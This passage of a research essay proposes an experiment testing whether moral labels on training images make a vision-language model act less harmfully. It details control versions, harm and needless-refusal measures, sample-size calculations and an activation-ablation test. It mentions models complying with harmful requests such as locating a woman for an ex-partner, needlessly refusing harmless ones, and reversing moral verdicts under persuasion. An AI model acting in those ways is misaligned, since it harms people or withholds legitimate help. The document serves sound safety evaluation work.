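These tests compare finished models on text alone, so they can't show whether moral labels on pictures would improve a vision-language model's behaviour. The experiment below is an original proposal for testing this. Its closest precedent, by Condez and colleagues, compared CLIP trained with and without moral labels, but measured retrieval rather than behaviour.

The researchers would make six versions of one vision-language model. Five would train on the same pictures for the same number of steps, and the versions with labels would learn to write them after the caption.

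| Version | Extra training | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None (it gives the starting point) |
| Captions only | Pictures with ordinary captions | Further training on morally charged pictures is enough |
| Moral labels | The same, plus correct moral labels | None (it is the method under test) |
| Shuffled labels | The same, with the moral labels randomly reassigned | Practice with moral vocabulary is enough |
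| Emotional tone | The same, with equally detailed labels for emotional tone | Any careful labelling of people and moods is enough |
| Written principles | Captions only, with a page of principles in the instructions | Stating the principles works as well, without labels |

The shuffled labels serve the same purpose as the random rewards in Singh's experiment, but they could also harm the model. If a picture of a nurse feeding a patient is labeled "betrayal", the model may learn something false. The model trained on correct labels could then outperform the one trained on shuffled labels only because the shuffled labels did harm, so it also has to outperform a model trained on captions alone.

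Emotional tone is the hardest factor to control for, because cruelty usually looks unpleasant and kindness usually looks pleasant. The test needs pictures in which mood and morality don't match, such as a sad but innocent funeral, or a cheerful party whose guests have locked a frightened man in a cupboard. A model that has learned only to detect mood would rate the funeral as morally worse than the party.

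The written principles would stay in the instructions during the tests, but the moral labels would not appear there. This makes the comparison less controlled, but it matches how developers would use the two methods. The researchers should also train every version several times from different random starting points, since a single run could do well or badly by luck.

### What to measure

The test should mainly measure whether the model acts harmfully. In some trials, a user would ask for help with something harmful, such as identifying a woman's home from a photograph so that an ex-partner can find her. In others, the model would work as an agent with a target to meet, and nobody would mention ethics. It might choose a news site's lead photograph and be rewarded for clicks. People who don't know which version of the model produced an action should judge whether it was harmful.

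*Position* (2026), a paper about evaluations of moral reasoning, argues that researchers test which values a model has but neglect whether it can work out what those values require in practice. Some trials should therefore involve harms that no label or principle names directly. A model may correctly state that it should protect privacy, for instance, but fail to recognize that a school badge in a photograph reveals where a child spends the day.

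A convincing test would pair every harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar, such as a man asking where an old photograph of his childhood home was taken. The harmless requests measure how often the model refuses needlessly.

Each case should also appear as text, as a picture, and as the same text printed on a blank background, to separate the effect of the scene from the effect of reading words in an image. Because raters disagree, people from communities that supplied none of the training labels should judge some of the outputs. If only the labellers' communities see an improvement, the model has learned those communities' standards rather than safer conduct in general.

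A convincing test should include separate trials of how models respond to hostile pressure, and these should cover many moral concerns. When Liu and colleagues tried to persuade vision-language models to change their moral verdicts, one model with 7 billion parameters reversed 37.6% of them on average. The rate was 23.4% for pictures about harm and 50.8% for pictures about respect, so a test limited to harm would have made the model seem much harder to sway than it was.

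The last measurement tests whether moral representation causes the improvement. Researchers would find the direction v, of length 1, that separates moral from non-moral pictures in the model's activations. During the tests, they would replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (v · h)v

which removes whatever part of h lies along v. If v is (1, 0) and h is (2, 7), the result is (0, 7). If the version with moral labels then behaves no better than the one with captions only, its improvement depended on that direction. Removing a random direction, or the one for emotional tone, should do much less damage. Otherwise the researchers may simply have disrupted the model.

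If the improvement remains after the researchers remove one direction, the labels may have helped in some other way, or the moral information may lie along several directions. Evidence from text models suggests that each moral foundation has a partly separate direction, so the researchers should also try removing all five.

### How many trials it would take

Suppose that the original model acts harmfully in 20% of trials and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 15%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The constants for these choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of trials for each version is about

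n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² = 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025 ≈ 902

or roughly 5,400 for all six versions.

This assumes the trials are independent. Ten wordings of the same request aren't, because a model that complies with one will often comply with the others. If each request has m wordings and their results have a correlation of ρ, the researchers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so each version needs about 3,300 trials, built from 330 requests. The extra trials are worth running, given how much paraphrasing changed the agents' choices.

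Researchers need fewer trials if they give every version the same requests. They can then use McNemar's test, which counts only the requests on which two versions behave differently. Rabby and colleagues used it to compare models' accuracy before and after users pushed back. If moral labels corrected the model's behaviour on 8% of requests and made it wrong on 3%, about 340 independent requests would be enough to detect the net gain of 5 points. Researchers can't know those percentages in advance, so planning for 900 is safer.

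Other parts of the experiment need more trials. Comparing moral labels with each of the other five versions gives five chances of a false alarm. A simple correction, using a 1% threshold for each comparison, raises the number to about 1,340. If labels for emotional tone already reduced harm to 17.5%, showing that moral labels reduced it further to 15% would take about 3,400 trials per version. Detecting a rise in needless refusals from 3% to 5% would take about 1,500 harmless requests. An experiment with a few hundred trials could easily miss all of these differences, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the labels didn't affect harm or needless refusals.

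### How to read the results

The researchers should publish their predictions before they start, because almost any mixture of results could look like a success afterwards.

| Result | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| Moral labels reduce harm more than every other version, without more needless refusals, and the gain disappears with the moral direction | Explicit moral grounding |
| Captions only do as well as moral labels | Models learn moral structure without labels |
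| Moral labels help only by the standards of the communities that supplied them | The cultural objection |
| Moral labels help in simple scenes but not when an unlabelled detail should change the verdict | The objection that labels are reductive |
| Written principles do at least as well as moral labels | Written principles |
| Emotional tone does as well as moral labels | None, since the moral content added nothing |
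| Harm falls, but needless refusals rise sharply | None, since the model may only have become more cautious |
| The model names moral concerns better but acts no more safely | None, since recognition was not what held it back |

Several of these outcomes could happen together. For example, moral labels might beat captions by a wide margin, but only when judged by the labellers' own standards. This would support both the claim by advocates of grounding that labels change conduct and the cultural critics' objection that the model learns the labellers' idea of good conduct.

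Even if moral labels did best on every measure, the result would apply only to one model and the kinds of harm tested. It would not show that the labels were morally correct, since a model can learn a mistaken standard and follow it consistently. The removal test also would not prove moral competence as Haas and colleagues define it. It could show that a representation of moral content affects the model's behavior, but a representation of what raters tend to condemn might pass the same test. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he told UAB Reporter that future ones might be.

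An experiment of this size would also miss rare disasters. If a model did nothing catastrophic in 900 independent trials, its true rate of catastrophic acts could still be as high as about 3 in 900, or 0.33%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handled a million requests a day would have more than 3,000 catastrophic failures daily.
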